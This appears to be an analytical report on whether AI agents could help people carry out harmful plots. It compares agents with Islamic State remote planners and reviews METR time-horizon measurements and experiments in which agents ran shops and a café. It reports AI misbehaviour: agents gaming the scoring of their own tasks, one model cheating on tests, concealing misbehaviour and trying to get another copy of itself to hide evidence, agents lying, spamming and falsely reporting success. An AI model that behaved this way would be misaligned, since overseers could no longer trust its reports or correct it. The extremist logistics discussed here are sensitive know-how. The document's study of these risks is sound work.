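A group that uses agents also still needs records. Shapiro and Siegel count even a group's oral history as a security risk, because captured members can reveal it. An agent's memory may be far more complete than any member's, and police who seize the computer may get all of it. The AI company may have kept records too. The leader also has to check the agent's work, because software can do something very like the shirking that worried Abu Hafs, as the 1,200 agents that gamed the scoring of their own tasks in July 2026 showed.

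The benefit would therefore be greatest for someone who needs a few helpers for work that can be done on a computer. A lone attacker with a simple plan has no subordinates to control. A large group could shed some clerks and fixers, but it would still have to supervise its fighters.

### The Islamic State's remote planners

The Islamic State used remote planners to run attacks abroad between about 2014 and 2017. They are the closest human precedent for an AI project manager, because their job was to organise plots and they did it almost entirely by message.

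*ISIL's Virtual Planners* (Gartenstein-Ross and Blackman, 2017) describes how ISIL's external operations division assigned planners to regions that matched their nationality and languages. Planners found sympathisers on social media, talked them through their doubts over encrypted messages, and helped them choose a target, a method and a date. Gartenstein-Ross and Blackman argue that planners could provide the services that physical networks once did.

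In one of their cases, a 23-year-old woman in southern France balked at the attack that Rachid Kassim, the planner for Europe, wanted her to carry out. Kassim put her in touch with two women who were already preparing an attack in Paris, much as a manager might move a reluctant employee to another project. The women's attempt failed and the police arrested them, but they had been strangers until Kassim introduced them.

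Hughes and Meleagrou-Hitchens (2017), in *The Threat to the United States from the Islamic State's Virtual Entrepreneurs*, found that Islamic State planners had been in contact with the plotters in at least eight of the 38 plots and attacks inspired by the group in the United States between March 2014 and March 2017, or 21%. The share was higher in Europe, where Nesser, Stenersen and Oftedal (2016), in *Jihadi Terrorism in Europe*, counted 38 plots with some link to the group between 2014 and October 2016. People in the group's networks had given online instruction in 19 of them. Nesser and his co-authors still thought it premature to talk of a new paradigm in recruitment.

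Hughes and Meleagrou-Hitchens call the planners a game changer. Some planners persuaded people who had hoped to travel to Syria to attack at home instead. One sent a recruit in Virginia a total of $700 through a relative in Sierra Leone. Planners also cost the group very little and made it easier for the group to claim attacks. But Hughes and Meleagrou-Hitchens admit that the planners' effect is hard to measure, and one of their own figures supports either view. Investigators believed that Kassim was behind more than half of the 17 plots that the French authorities foiled in 2016. This suggests that one man with a phone could drive many plots, but none of those plots succeeded.

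### Mueller's reply

The political scientist John Mueller replied in 2017 that remote planners had achieved very little. He counts seven American plots rather than eight, leaving out a man whose case was mainly about online propaganda and helping recruits reach Syria. The only people killed in the seven plots were some of the plotters. In five, the plotters were in touch with an FBI informant or undercover agent. One planner, Abu Sa'ad al-Sudani, introduced a recruit to an accomplice who was an informant, and another of his recruits had three accomplices, all working for the FBI.

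Some of the European plots killed people, but Mueller argues that only the murder of an elderly priest in northern France clearly owed much to a planner. Three attacks caused the great majority of the deaths from terrorism in Europe between 2014 and 2016. Cells that the Islamic State had trained and sent carried out two of them, and no evidence of contact with terrorists abroad had emerged in the third.

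A weakness of Mueller's evidence is that it documents the planners' failures better than any successes they had. A foiled plot produces a court file full of messages, often because an informant was reading them, whereas a successful attacker usually dies and the messages may stay encrypted. On the day that two men attacked an event in Garland, Texas, in 2015, one of them exchanged 109 encrypted messages with someone overseas, and the FBI could not read them.

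A comparison within the Islamic State partly avoids this problem. Cragin and Weil (2018), in *"Virtual Planners" in the Arsenal of Islamic State External Operations*, found that remotely planned attacks in Europe and the United States had been less successful than attacks by foreign fighters who had travelled to join the group and then returned. They added that attacks in Southeast Asia might be a warning of worse to come. The returned fighters may have had a support network that the remotely coached recruits lacked. Seven of the nine men who carried out the Paris attacks of November 2015 were returned fighters, and a network of about 30 people supported them (Cragin, 2025, *Foreign Terrorist Fighters*).

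The gap suggests that training and trusted comrades are more useful than advice by message. It may overstate their advantage, because the group could have kept its most serious projects for its best people. It also does not show that planners were useless. Testing that would require comparing coached sympathisers with similar sympathisers who had no planner, and none of these counts includes that comparison.

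### What went wrong in the coached plots

Better logistics would have made little difference to most of the American cases. All but two had an informant or undercover agent inside the plot. Of the other two groups, the FBI had received a tip about one and was watching the other, partly because of its contact with a planner. The recruits were also poorly suited to carrying out a plot. One was a mentally ill man with no money or job who had recently stabbed himself in the stomach, and the FBI's informants had to give him $40 for his shopping.

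Logistics mattered more in another case, in which planners tried for 17 months to get a small group in India to carry out an attack. One planner arranged for local criminals to supply weapons, but the group received two rusty pistols and unusable ammunition. He had nobody he trusted there to inspect the goods. The police had been listening to the group's calls in any case.

A 2017 plot in Australia went further than the others. A senior member of the Islamic State put his brothers in Sydney in touch with a planner, and the group sent them what they needed from abroad. According to the Australian police, the brothers built a working device. They abandoned the attempt at the airport, and Lebanon's interior minister said they did so because their luggage was over the airline's weight limit. If so, the plot failed because of a detail that a competent assistant would check. But the Australian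 police were confident that airport security would have found the device, and Lebanese intelligence had been monitoring the brothers' phones since 2016.

This plot succeeded in the stages where planners usually failed, perhaps because the participants were family. The planner did not have to find strangers online or guess whether they were reliable. The trust they already had helped them overcome the execution barriers, and an agent could not have supplied it.

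Gartenstein-Ross, Shear and Jones (2019), in *Virtual Plotters. Drones. Weaponized AI?*, offer a broader reply to sceptics like Mueller. They argue that violent groups usually do badly when they first try a new technology, but learn while companies improve the product for ordinary customers. Eventually the groups make a breakthrough, and governments and companies then develop countermeasures. On this view, it is a mistake to dismiss a technology because of early failures, which are part of learning.

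The argument is a useful warning against judging AI by the first clumsy attempts to misuse it. It is less convincing as a defence of the remote planners, because it could lead readers to treat every failure as a sign of later success. Gartenstein-Ross and colleagues do say that a breakthrough is not inevitable. In the United States, the countermeasures came before any breakthrough was visible. Hughes and Meleagrou-Hitchens recorded six plots with planners in 2015 and one in 2016, by which time Western strikes had killed several leading planners.

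Remote planning continued, and a later case may count against Mueller. According to Lawfare, a US publication on national security, the gunmen who attacked a Moscow concert hall in March 2024 were allegedly recruited by an online preacher who guided them through the messaging app Telegram. One gunman described the contact and an offer of payment in an interrogation video. Statements to interrogators are weak evidence, but if this one is true, remote recruitment contributed to a far deadlier attack than any in Mueller's record.

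### Where the comparison with AI breaks down

Planners gave their recruits approval and encouragement as well as organisation. One plotter in New York asked the planner Junaid Hussain whether his friend was permitted to die in an attack, and Hussain said yes. His answer had authority because he belonged to the Islamic State and was living in its territory. An AI agent has no such standing. Planners also sought out recruits, and Indian officials believed that one planner was in touch with more than 800 Indians. An agent ordinarily works for someone who has already decided to use it. Broekaert and Clarke expect chatbots to take over more of the planners' role, which is plausible for practical advice. But if the planners contributed mainly approval and encouragement, an agent that took over only their logistics would replace the less important part of their work.

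In other ways an agent would be the better planner. The Islamic State never had many people who could do this work, and they were vulnerable to airstrikes. Software can run in many copies at once. That makes a low success rate less reassuring, because the expected number of successful attacks is

(number of attempts) × (chance that each succeeds).

Suppose a group makes ten attempts at an attack, each with a 20% chance of success. On average, two will succeed. With 40 attempts at a 10% chance each, the average is four. But making four times as many attempts requires many more people willing to attack, or the same people trying repeatedly without being arrested. An agent that helps with the work does not by itself provide either.

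Coached recruits also had to expose themselves by contacting known terrorists, often starting on open social media, where the police were looking for them. Someone who uses a commercial agent doesn't need to contact a terrorist. This could be a larger advantage than any improvement in scheduling, but it lasts only as long as the plot needs no other people.

The planners had an organisation behind them, a practical advantage that an ordinary AI agent lacks. They could ask colleagues for money, parts and introductions to criminals. An agent can make a payment, but it has no long-standing contacts among smugglers. Neither a planner nor an agent can inspect a delivery of pistols or meet a new accomplice face to face to judge whether he works for the FBI. Mueller pointed out that the FBI's people could be there in person and knew the area or could ask the local police about it. They would have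 the same advantage over a plotter whose only partner was software.

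## How reliably do AI agents finish long tasks?

To do the work of a remote planner or project manager, an AI agent would have to keep a long job on course. The best agents can now finish software tasks that would take a skilled person about a working week. They do much worse on work that needs judgement, and they sometimes report success when they have failed.

### How METR measures a time horizon

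METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, produces the best-known measure of how long a task agents can handle. This measure, the time horizon, is the length of task that an agent completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%. METR measures length by the time a skilled person would need, so the horizon describes how hard a task is, not how long the agent can run. Agents are usually several times faster than people on the tasks they complete.

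As METR explains in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the method starts with a collection of tasks. Until November 2026 there were 228 of them, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. Each task is self-contained, has clear instructions and leads to a result that a program can score. METR pays professionals with about five years' experience to do the tasks as quickly as they can, and takes the geometric mean of the successful times. It then gives each agent six separate attempts at every task, and reviewers look for runs in which the agent cheated. Finally, METR fits a curve that predicts the agent's chance of success from the time a person needs. One way to write this curve is

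p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^k),

where t is the human time, p(t) is the agent's chance of success, h is the 50% horizon and k is how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the chance is one half.

An 80% horizon is the task length at which the same curve predicts an 80% success rate. It is shorter than the 50% horizon because agents are more reliable on shorter tasks. Setting p to 0.8 gives a length of h × (1/4)^(1/k). If an agent has a 50% horizon of 16 hours and k is 1, its 80% horizon is four hours and its 99% horizon is just under ten minutes. A steeper curve would bring these figures closer together. METR does not publish 99% horizons because it would need many more very short tasks, and a few faulty ones could distort the result.

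The curve also assumes that each tenfold increase in the time a task takes humans adds the same amount of difficulty. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, tested this on METR's tasks and found that difficulty for AI hardly rises between two-minute and 30-minute tasks. Going from three minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours. The best models passed the 30-minute mark some time ago, so the finding mostly affects how impressive their earlier progress looks.

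An agent with a 50% success rate may succeed consistently on some tasks and fail consistently on others. METR gives the example of GPT-5, which had a 50% time horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Retrying would have helped only on the tasks with mixed results.

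METR counts a thousand one-hour maths problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, not as one long task. Its typical long task is more like debugging a complex system, where each repair exposes a new fault and the worker has to remember what they have already tried. Organising a festival involves both kinds of work. Hiring toilets and applying for a licence are separate errands, but rearranging the schedule when the headline act cancels requires knowing everything agreed so far. An agent with a modest time horizon might manage most of the errands but still be unable to run the project.

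### The latest figures

From 2019 to early 2025, the 50% horizon of the best models doubled about every seven months. METR later estimated that it had doubled every 89 days since 2024. In January 2026 the researcher Ajeya Cotra, who has since joined METR, predicted a horizon of about 24 hours by the end of the year. By early March, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had reached about 12 hours, and Cotra called her forecast much too conservative in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026).

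In May METR reported a time horizon of at least 16 hours for an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. It gave no exact figure because its measurements above 16 hours are unreliable. According to the technology news site The Decoder, METR thought it could still use the tasks to identify a much more capable model, but not to compare models precisely in that range.

The cause is a shortage of hard tasks. To find the point where an agent succeeds half the time, METR needs plenty of tasks that the agent fails, and the strongest models fail very few. Only 31 of the 228 tasks would take a person eight hours or more, and METR had timed people on just five of those, so the other times are estimates.

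The time horizon METR (2026) estimated for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol depended on how it treated cheating. The model sometimes exploited a fault in the test or used a forbidden method instead of solving the task. In one case it extracted hidden code that described the expected answer. METR normally counts such attempts as failures, which gave a horizon of 11.3 hours. Leaving them out gave 71 hours, and counting them as successes gave more than 270 hours. METR did not regard any of these figures as a robust measurement.

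| Model | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 5.3 hours | 2.8 to 12 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | About 12 hours | 5.3 to 66 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview | At least 16 hours | No precise estimate |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, cheating counted as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, cheating attempts left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, cheating counted as success | Over 270 hours | Beyond the reliable range |

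The trend in METR's time horizons is more trustworthy than any single horizon. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a reanalysis on the forum LessWrong, allowed for uncertainty in METR's figures for how long the tasks take people. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. But if METR's human times were wrong by as much as individual people's times differ from one another, the horizons would be 2.3 times too high or too low.

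METR has since added much longer and more open-ended tasks, and the results appear in an update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 20 November 2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon is doubling roughly every 3.6 months.

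At that rate, the horizon would double twice more, to about a working month, by the summer of 2027. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa and colleagues, 2025), which introduced the method, had projected that the horizon would reach a month between mid-2028 and mid-2031.

In the same update, models did much worse on tasks that need judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff considered none of them useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Developers can train a model by trial and error more easily on code, where a program can check each answer immediately, than on tasks where success is vague or takes months to become clear, both of which are partly true of organising a project.

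### Work judged by an employer's standards

METR warns against treating an eight-hour horizon as the ability to do a day's work in an ordinary job. Its tasks require no familiarity with a company or its past decisions, so the fairer comparison is with a new employee or a freelancer. Most jobs also involve dealing with other people and produce results that a program cannot score. METR found that agents did worse on messier tasks, and their performance dropped substantially when METR judged their work as a whole instead of scoring it automatically.

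In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) tested agents on tasks that staff at their research organisation, Epoch AI, do regularly, such as planning research and designing graphics. They marked the results by the criteria they would apply to an employee. In October the best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the criteria on average. Hong and colleagues count this as failure because a manager would have rejected every piece of work or sent it back. They had removed one task from the test, making a basic chart, because Fable 5.1 could usually do it acceptably at the first attempt.

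*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models in its November round, and none met the employee standard on any task. Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%, although the two roughly tie on Epoch AI's index of benchmark results. Two Claude models did match a contractor at analysing a data centre. If the two rounds are comparable, the best score rose by 17 points in under a month, so the failures may not last long.

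An employer's standard may be too strict for an errand, where the result only has to be good enough. But an average score doesn't show which criteria the agent missed. An order for a one-day festival with the right item, price and address but the wrong delivery date meets three of four criteria and is still useless.

OpenAI has published figures on the research tasks that its own staff hand to agents, in *Research acceleration* (2026). EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives the main results:

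| Time a person would need | Completed without human help, March 2026 | Completed without human help, October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

These figures imply that OpenAI's agents had a 50% horizon of only a few hours on this work in October, while METR's tasks suggest one of a working week. Part of the gap arises because OpenAI does not count a task as a success if a researcher stepped in, even if the agent might have finished it alone. Researchers also choose which tasks to hand over, and they may choose harder or easier ones as the agents improve.

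The commentator Ramez Naam thinks the gap discredits the most dramatic forecasts. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compared the companies' internal figures with estimates that extend METR's chart to newer models using Epoch AI's index. At an 80% success rate, the estimated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's own figure and 41 times as long as Google's. These ratios depend on that extrapolation and on treating different kinds of task as equivalent, but the direction of the gap is convincing because METR had already warned that its tasks are cleaner than real work.

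Success at OpenAI also varied by task. Agents completed 79% of jobs monitoring a training run, the long computation that produces a new model, but only 25% of jobs writing the code that runs finished models for users. Monitoring mostly requires sustained attention, so persistence may be the easiest execution barrier for an agent to overcome. It can be expensive, though, as the heaviest users among the researchers run up bills of $23,000 a day for coding agents, according to Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*.

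The Remote Labor Index covers a wider range of work. It measures how many of 240 real freelance projects, in 23 fields, an agent completes to a standard that a client would accept. The best agent completed 2.5% and GPT-5 completed 1.7%, according to a reader's comment below Hong and colleagues' article. Agents have improved greatly since GPT-5 came out in August 2025, so these results from that time are now useful mainly for showing why projects failed. The work was below a professional standard in about 46% of the failures, and the files were incomplete or unusable in another 36%.

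### How long runs go wrong

In early 2025, METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* observed that agents seemed to struggle more with stringing actions together than with any single step. Agents can now string together far more actions, but in a longer run an early mistake can still affect more of the later steps.

Agents can lose context on long tasks. A model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, so it works partly from notes or summaries of its earlier steps. If a summary leaves out a decision or a failed attempt, the agent may reverse the decision or repeat the attempt. A success rate doesn't measure how often this happens, because a task counts as a failure whether the agent forgot an instruction or misunderstood it.

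Agents can also stop too early. The incomplete files in the Remote Labor Index are the clearest examples. Less obviously, agents can settle for the first version that looks finished. Hong found that even the newest models relied on their first attempts and preferred their own output to better human work. People do this too, but a colleague or client usually sends the work back.

False reports of success are more serious, and some are honest mistakes. When GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment for Hong and colleagues, it set the limit on answer length too low, and 22% of the runs returned no answer. The agent then reported these failures as an important finding about the models it was testing, and anyone who read only its report would have believed it.

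Other false reports look more like deception. METR detected a higher rate of cheating in GPT-5.6 Sol than in any other public model it had tested with the same software. It also described the model as concealing misbehaviour, and OpenAI's incident reports describe attempts by the model to get another copy of itself to hide evidence. METR thinks the wording of instructions can affect how often a model cheats, so the rate in its tests may not apply to other work. It was also somewhat reassured that OpenAI had noticed and reported these incidents.

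The pilot experiment also shows poor recovery from a surprise. A fifth of the runs came back empty, which would have made a careful researcher suspect the set-up. Agents cope better when a surprise comes with a clear signal, such as an error message. Such signals are common in programming, but people seldom give them. A suspicious supplier may just stop replying, and the agent then has to decide, without an explanation, whether to wait, ask again or look elsewhere.

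### Mistakes that nobody can undo

Most of these tests let an agent recover from its mistakes. It can run faulty code, see that it fails and try again without affecting anyone outside the test. But retrying helps less than a 50% success rate might suggest. Four independent attempts, each with a 50% chance of success, would produce at least one success 94% of the time. GPT-5 failed every attempt at about a third of the tasks near its horizon, so no number of attempts would have taken it beyond roughly two thirds of them. Repeated attempts also help only if somebody can tell which one succeeded and the failures do no damage.

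Outside a test, an agent cannot undo some actions, such as sending an email or making an odd request to a stranger. A company can redo a poor draft in an afternoon, but a plotter whose agent contacts the wrong person may not get a second attempt, because tips from the public are among the main reasons authorities foil plots. A 50% horizon is therefore a poor guide to this kind of work. The relevant figure is the horizon at about 99%, which METR cannot yet measure and which must be far shorter. Reliability matters less for many online crimes, because a failed attempt often does the criminal little harm.

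A human supervisor can repair some failures more easily than others. Early stopping is usually easy to fix, because the supervisor can see that the work is unfinished and tell the agent to continue. Lost context takes more effort, but a written plan and regular checks will catch much of it, provided the agent has not already acted on an outdated instruction. If it has confirmed caterers for the old date, for example, someone has to call them to change the booking. When an agent handles an error badly, the supervisor can repair the problem if the agent pauses and asks for help, but much less easily if it improvises with other people.

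False reports do the most harm because supervisors rely on reports to find an agent's other mistakes. Supervisors can only catch false reports by checking the work itself, which takes time and sometimes expertise. The festival's organiser can easily confirm that the toilets have arrived, but cannot tell whether an agent's calculations for the stage roof are sound. Supervision therefore works better for errands and schedules than for technical work, which people often can't check unless they have the skill to do it themselves.

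Agents can lower the execution barriers without being fully reliable. If checking a booking takes two minutes and making it takes an hour, an agent that gets four in five right still saves most of the work. A project lasting months still needs someone to stay involved, remember the plan and notice when a report does not fit the facts. Agents reduce the hours a project takes more than they reduce the need for a competent person in charge.

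## Can agents buy, hire and schedule in the physical world?

AI agents have opened a shop and a café, hired the staff and ordered the stock. They used a company's money, lease and legal identity, and people regularly had to correct them. These experiments are the closest lawful test of whether agents can overcome the logistical and project-management barriers to a harmful scheme, because the agents had to deal with suppliers, employees and officials over several months.

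Most of the businesses lost money, but profit is a poor measure of whether an agent could help with a harmful scheme. A plotter doesn't need paying customers, and an agent that overpays for everything on a plotter's list has still obtained it all. More useful measures are whether the right goods and people arrived on time, and who had to step in.

### Project Vend

In spring 2025 Anthropic had its model Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a small shop in its San Francisco office for about a month. The shop was a refrigerator with baskets on top and a tablet for paying. The agent, nicknamed Claudius, chose the stock, set prices and exchanged messages with customers, who were Anthropic employees. Staff from Andon Labs, a start-up that tests AI systems, restocked the shop.

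In Anthropic's *Project Vend*, the agent searched the web for real suppliers but could not send real emails. Andon Labs played the wholesaler without telling the agent. The experiment therefore tested whether an agent could find a seller, but not whether it could persuade one.

The agent was good at finding sellers. When staff asked for a Dutch brand of chocolate milk, it quickly found two specialists in Dutch products. Its business judgement was much worse. When a customer offered $100 for a six-pack of a soft drink that cost $15 online, the agent replied only that it would keep the request in mind. It told customers to pay into an account that did not exist. It sold metal cubes for less than it had paid, and let customers talk it into discounts and free goods. After one employee questioned the discounts, it announced that it would end them, but brought them back within days.

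In the strangest episode, which lasted overnight, the agent invented a conversation with a non-existent Andon Labs employee and then told customers it would deliver their orders in person, wearing a blue blazer. Anthropic never established the cause.

For the second phase, Anthropic switched to newer models and added better tools. The agent could now keep customer records, see what it had paid for each item, compare suppliers in a web browser and collect payment before placing an order. The business expanded to New York and London, and weekly losses had become rare by December 2025. In *Project Vend: Phase two* (2025), Anthropic attributes much of the improvement to a simple procedure that required the agent to check prices and delivery times before quoting them to customers.

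Anthropic had less success when it gave the agent a manager, a second agent named Seymour Cash that set sales targets and approved or rejected financial decisions. Discounts fell by about 80%, but Cash approved requests for lenient treatment of customers about eight times as often as it refused them, and refunds tripled. The two agents sometimes exchanged messages all night about "eternal transcendence". They ran on the same underlying model, so the manager shared many of the shopkeeper's blind spots. Adding a second agent therefore doesn't easily replace the competent person that a long project needs.

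People also continued to step in. The agent had no access to payments, so a person had to check every purchase. One employee stopped it from signing an onion contract that a 1958 US law forbids. Another pointed out that it had no authority to hire the security guard it was negotiating with, and that its offer of $10 an hour was well below California's minimum wage.

Reporters at the *Wall Street Journal* manipulated an AI-run vending machine in their newsroom even more easily than Anthropic's staff had. Vending Times' *Andon launches AI-run store in San Francisco* (2026) reports that they got it to give away products and to buy a PlayStation and a live fish. Most suppliers and shoppers would not try to make an agent fail, as these customers did, but a plotter's agent might well meet someone trying to mislead it, such as an undercover officer.

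Running a vending machine is now close to a solved problem for agents. In an August 2025 safety report, Andon Labs said that none of its agents had made a meaningful profit, despite regular help from staff. By the end of that year the best models could run a machine profitably, according to *Andon Labs が Pion を公開した理由* (technews, 2026), a Japanese summary of the company's account. Andon Labs co-founder Lukas Petersson said in June 2026 that he doubted humans could do much better. Petersson has a product to promote, but Anthropic's results also show rapid improvement.

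### A shop, a café and 15 start-ups

In April 2026 Andon Labs moved on to larger businesses. It signed a three-year lease on a shop in San Francisco and gave an agent called Luna $100,000, a corporate card and internet access. Luna, which runs on Claude Sonnet 4.6, had to open the shop and make a profit. *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* (Stan, 2026) reports that Luna designed the brand, chose the stock, set the prices and opening hours, commissioned a mural and hired staff. The shop, Andon Market, sells books, candles, games and other gifts.

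By September its $100,000 had fallen to $60,000. Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026) quotes a local reporter who found no other customers there on a sunny afternoon and wrote that revenue was far below the cost of running the AI. Barmann (2026), in *That AI Store Manager In Cow Hollow Just Fired Its First Human*, saw no purpose for the shop except marketing Andon Labs. If so, the agent had an advantage over most new shopkeepers, because news coverage brought in curious visitors.

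The company's café in Stockholm opened the same month under an agent called Mona, which runs on Google's Gemini. The café had a much smaller budget, about $21,000. By early May it had taken $5,700 in sales and had less than $5,000 of the budget left, although some of the money had gone on setup. Curiosity drew 50 to 80 customers a day at first. By November the café had fewer than ten purchases on most days, and running Mona often cost as much as the day's revenue or more, according to Tuutti (2026), in *Mona, the AI running a Stockholm café, still can't turn a profit*.

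Rent and wages make it hard for anyone to run a shop at a profit, and neither agent used the strongest models available by the end of the year. A newer test avoids both problems. In Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench*, three leading models each started five online businesses with $1,000 apiece. Andon Labs gave each business a US bank account, a debit card, a way to take payments, a browser and email (Faisal, 2026, *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours*). All 15 lost money during the 77-hour test, even before the cost of running the models.

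| Model | Sales | Revenue | Average loss per business |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0 | $0 | $89 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 11 | $698 | $203 |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 1 | $128 | $256 |

GPT-6.2 Astra came first by doing very little, spending only $65 per business on advertising and turning away customers because it read a 24-hour delivery rule too literally. Three days is also a short time to judge any new business. The test is better evidence of whether models can set up a business than of whether they can earn money from it. All three models set up working businesses within days once they had an account and a card.

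Agents may do better when they take over a business that already works. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Skyfall AI launches Steve-001 to run 3 businesses it acquired* that one of the three more than doubled its monthly revenue under the company's agent, while another's was still 3% below its level at purchase. These figures are for revenue rather than profit, and nobody knows how the businesses would have done under a human manager.

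An agent that takes over an existing business can still fail. In Bottleneck Labs' *GPT 5.6 Sol Ran a Real Business*, the agent took over a working phone app and ran it for 24 hours. It made some legitimate improvements to the code, then spent most of the day looking for a way to reach customers. It lied, sent spam and brought in no new revenue.

### Buying

Agents can do most of the routine work of procurement. Mona arranged the café's electricity and internet, opened accounts with bread and pastry wholesalers, and obtained a permit for outdoor seating. Luna corresponds with vendors and tracks deliveries. In *On Running a Real Business*, a post published under the shop's name, Luna says the decisions it made without approval included ordering tinned seafood and greeting cards, and that it consults a "Board" when its tools break or it is unsure of strategy. An agent's description of its own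 independence is weak evidence, but a shop clerk also describes Luna dealing with the vendors.

The agents' worst mistakes were in deciding what to buy and how much. Landymore (2026), in *Researchers Put Google Gemini in Charge of an Entire Coffee Shop*, reports that Mona bought 3,000 rubber gloves, 6,000 napkins and four first-aid kits for a café with a handful of employees. It also bought 120 eggs, although the café has no stove. When the baristas objected, Mona suggested cooking the eggs in a high-speed oven, and the baristas explained that they would probably explode. Willison (2026) quotes Andon Labs' account of the "Hall of Shame", a shelf where the staff displayed Mona's odder purchases.

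Hanna Petersson of Andon Labs blamed the over-ordering on Mona's limited memory, which made it forget orders it had already placed. Better record-keeping could prevent such mistakes, as it did in Project Vend. The mistake with the eggs was different, because it came from missing information about the kitchen. Mona could have asked what equipment the kitchen had, but did not recognize the need to ask.

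*Anthropic's office launched an AI-run vending machine* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports a more serious failure in a live purchasing test in 2026. About 25 journalists at *Fortune* asked an Andon Labs agent to obtain items for a conference. The agent lost track of several orders and recorded purchases it had not made. It then ordered everything the night before the event, and the goods arrived barely in time. Petersson said the agent does well with a single task but struggles with a hundred at once. This weakness matters in a project where one missing item can hold up everything else.

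All this buying was easier because Andon Labs provided the money and accounts, and the suppliers were happy to sell bread to a café. Even so, agents sometimes needed human help. GPT-6.2 Astra asked for it 21 times and would not accept websites' terms of service on behalf of a business. Stein found rapid growth in tools that let agents carry out financial transactions, so access to money is becoming less of an obstacle.

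### Keeping to a schedule

Scheduling has gone worse than buying, mainly because the agents lose track of earlier commitments. On some days Mona ordered too much bread, and on others it missed the ordering deadline, so the baristas had to take sandwiches off the menu. One barista told the news agency AFP that Mona sent messages at all hours of the night and forgot his holiday requests, according to Nova News' *Can AI chatbot Mona run a coffee shop?*

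One such lapse, involving a shop worker, continued for months. Luna had written an attendance policy and then lost track of it. The worker arrived late for 17 of 23 shifts. Luna gave warnings and arranged extra training but took no contractual action. It recommended dismissal only after Andon Labs eventually asked it to search its memory for its own rules and judge whether the worker was still suitable. People at the company reviewed the recommendation and carried it out. Petersson thought a human boss would have acted much sooner.

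These were simple planning problems. A calendar and a weekly reminder would have prevented most of them, and agents can already use both. The second phase of Project Vend included a tool for setting reminders, and the clerk at Andon Market praised Luna's flexibility when employees need time off. The remaining weakness is that an agent may not check its records at the right moment unless someone or something prompts it.

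The people around the agents made up for many of these mistakes. Baristas changed the menu when the bread was late, and a shop that isn't ready on time can open a week later. When work depends on several things happening on one particular day, people may not have time to correct such mistakes.

The agents did persist, however. Mona was still running the café in November, seven months after it opened, though the novelty had worn off and it had hardly any customers. Many people would have given up. Sustained work therefore looks like the barrier that agents handle best, provided that persistence is useful without good judgement.

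### Hiring and managing people

Claw Times reports that within five minutes of starting, Luna had created profiles on three job and classified-advertising sites, written a job description and uploaded the company's articles of incorporation. More than 100 people applied. Luna interviewed about 20 of them by video call with its camera off, and told them it was an AI only if they asked. It turned down science students who were curious about the experiment but had no retail experience, and hired two full-time workers. Mona recruited its baristas in much the same way, with interviews of about half an hour.

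People are evidently willing to work for an AI manager, at least when a real employer backs it. Andon Labs formally employs everyone at the San Francisco shop, with guaranteed pay and full legal protection, and says that nobody's livelihood depends on an AI's judgement alone. At the café, the company was prepared to intervene if Mona had set wages too low. Swedish labour authorities also inspected the café and passed it. Applicants therefore had good reasons for trust that had little to do with the agent.

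Managing the staff afterwards was harder. A clerk told *IEEE Spectrum* that it was "almost like I'm running the store", with an AI that has a checklist. He sometimes ignored Luna's instructions because following them would have left the sales floor empty. Luna also repeatedly mistook an electrical cover in photographs for a loose coaster and asked him to pick it up. He still called it a decent manager. Much of the coordination worked because a sensible person in the store decided which instructions to follow.

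The AI Village, run by the nonprofit Sage, gave agents less support. It provides several agents with their own computers and a group chat, and lets the public watch them pursue a common goal. In 2025 the goal was to write a story and celebrate it in person with 100 people. The agents held the event in a San Francisco park that June. About 23 of the intended 100 people came, and a human volunteer ran it on the day. The result is impressive for models far weaker than today's, and the event resembles the park festival more closely than any shop does. But the agents missed their attendance target, and using a public park spared them most of the work of finding premises.

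Agents can also look for helpers on purpose-built marketplaces. RentAHuman, which opened in February 2026, lets people offer to run physical errands that an agent can commission and pay for. Large numbers of people signed up within days, but that shows only that people want the money. A *Wired* reporter who offered his services there earned nothing in his first days and found that the work on offer was mostly publicity for AI start-ups. It is therefore unclear how often agents have successfully hired strangers to do physical tasks they needed done.

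Such marketplaces could matter because they make up for an agent's most obvious limitation, its inability to do physical work. They suit small, self-contained errands that a stranger can complete from written instructions, but are much less suited to work that requires skill, judgement or loyalty. The agent also has to rely on the stranger's report or photographs to know whether the errand went well, and Luna's trouble with the electrical cover suggests that photographs are not always enough.

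### When the work has to stay secret

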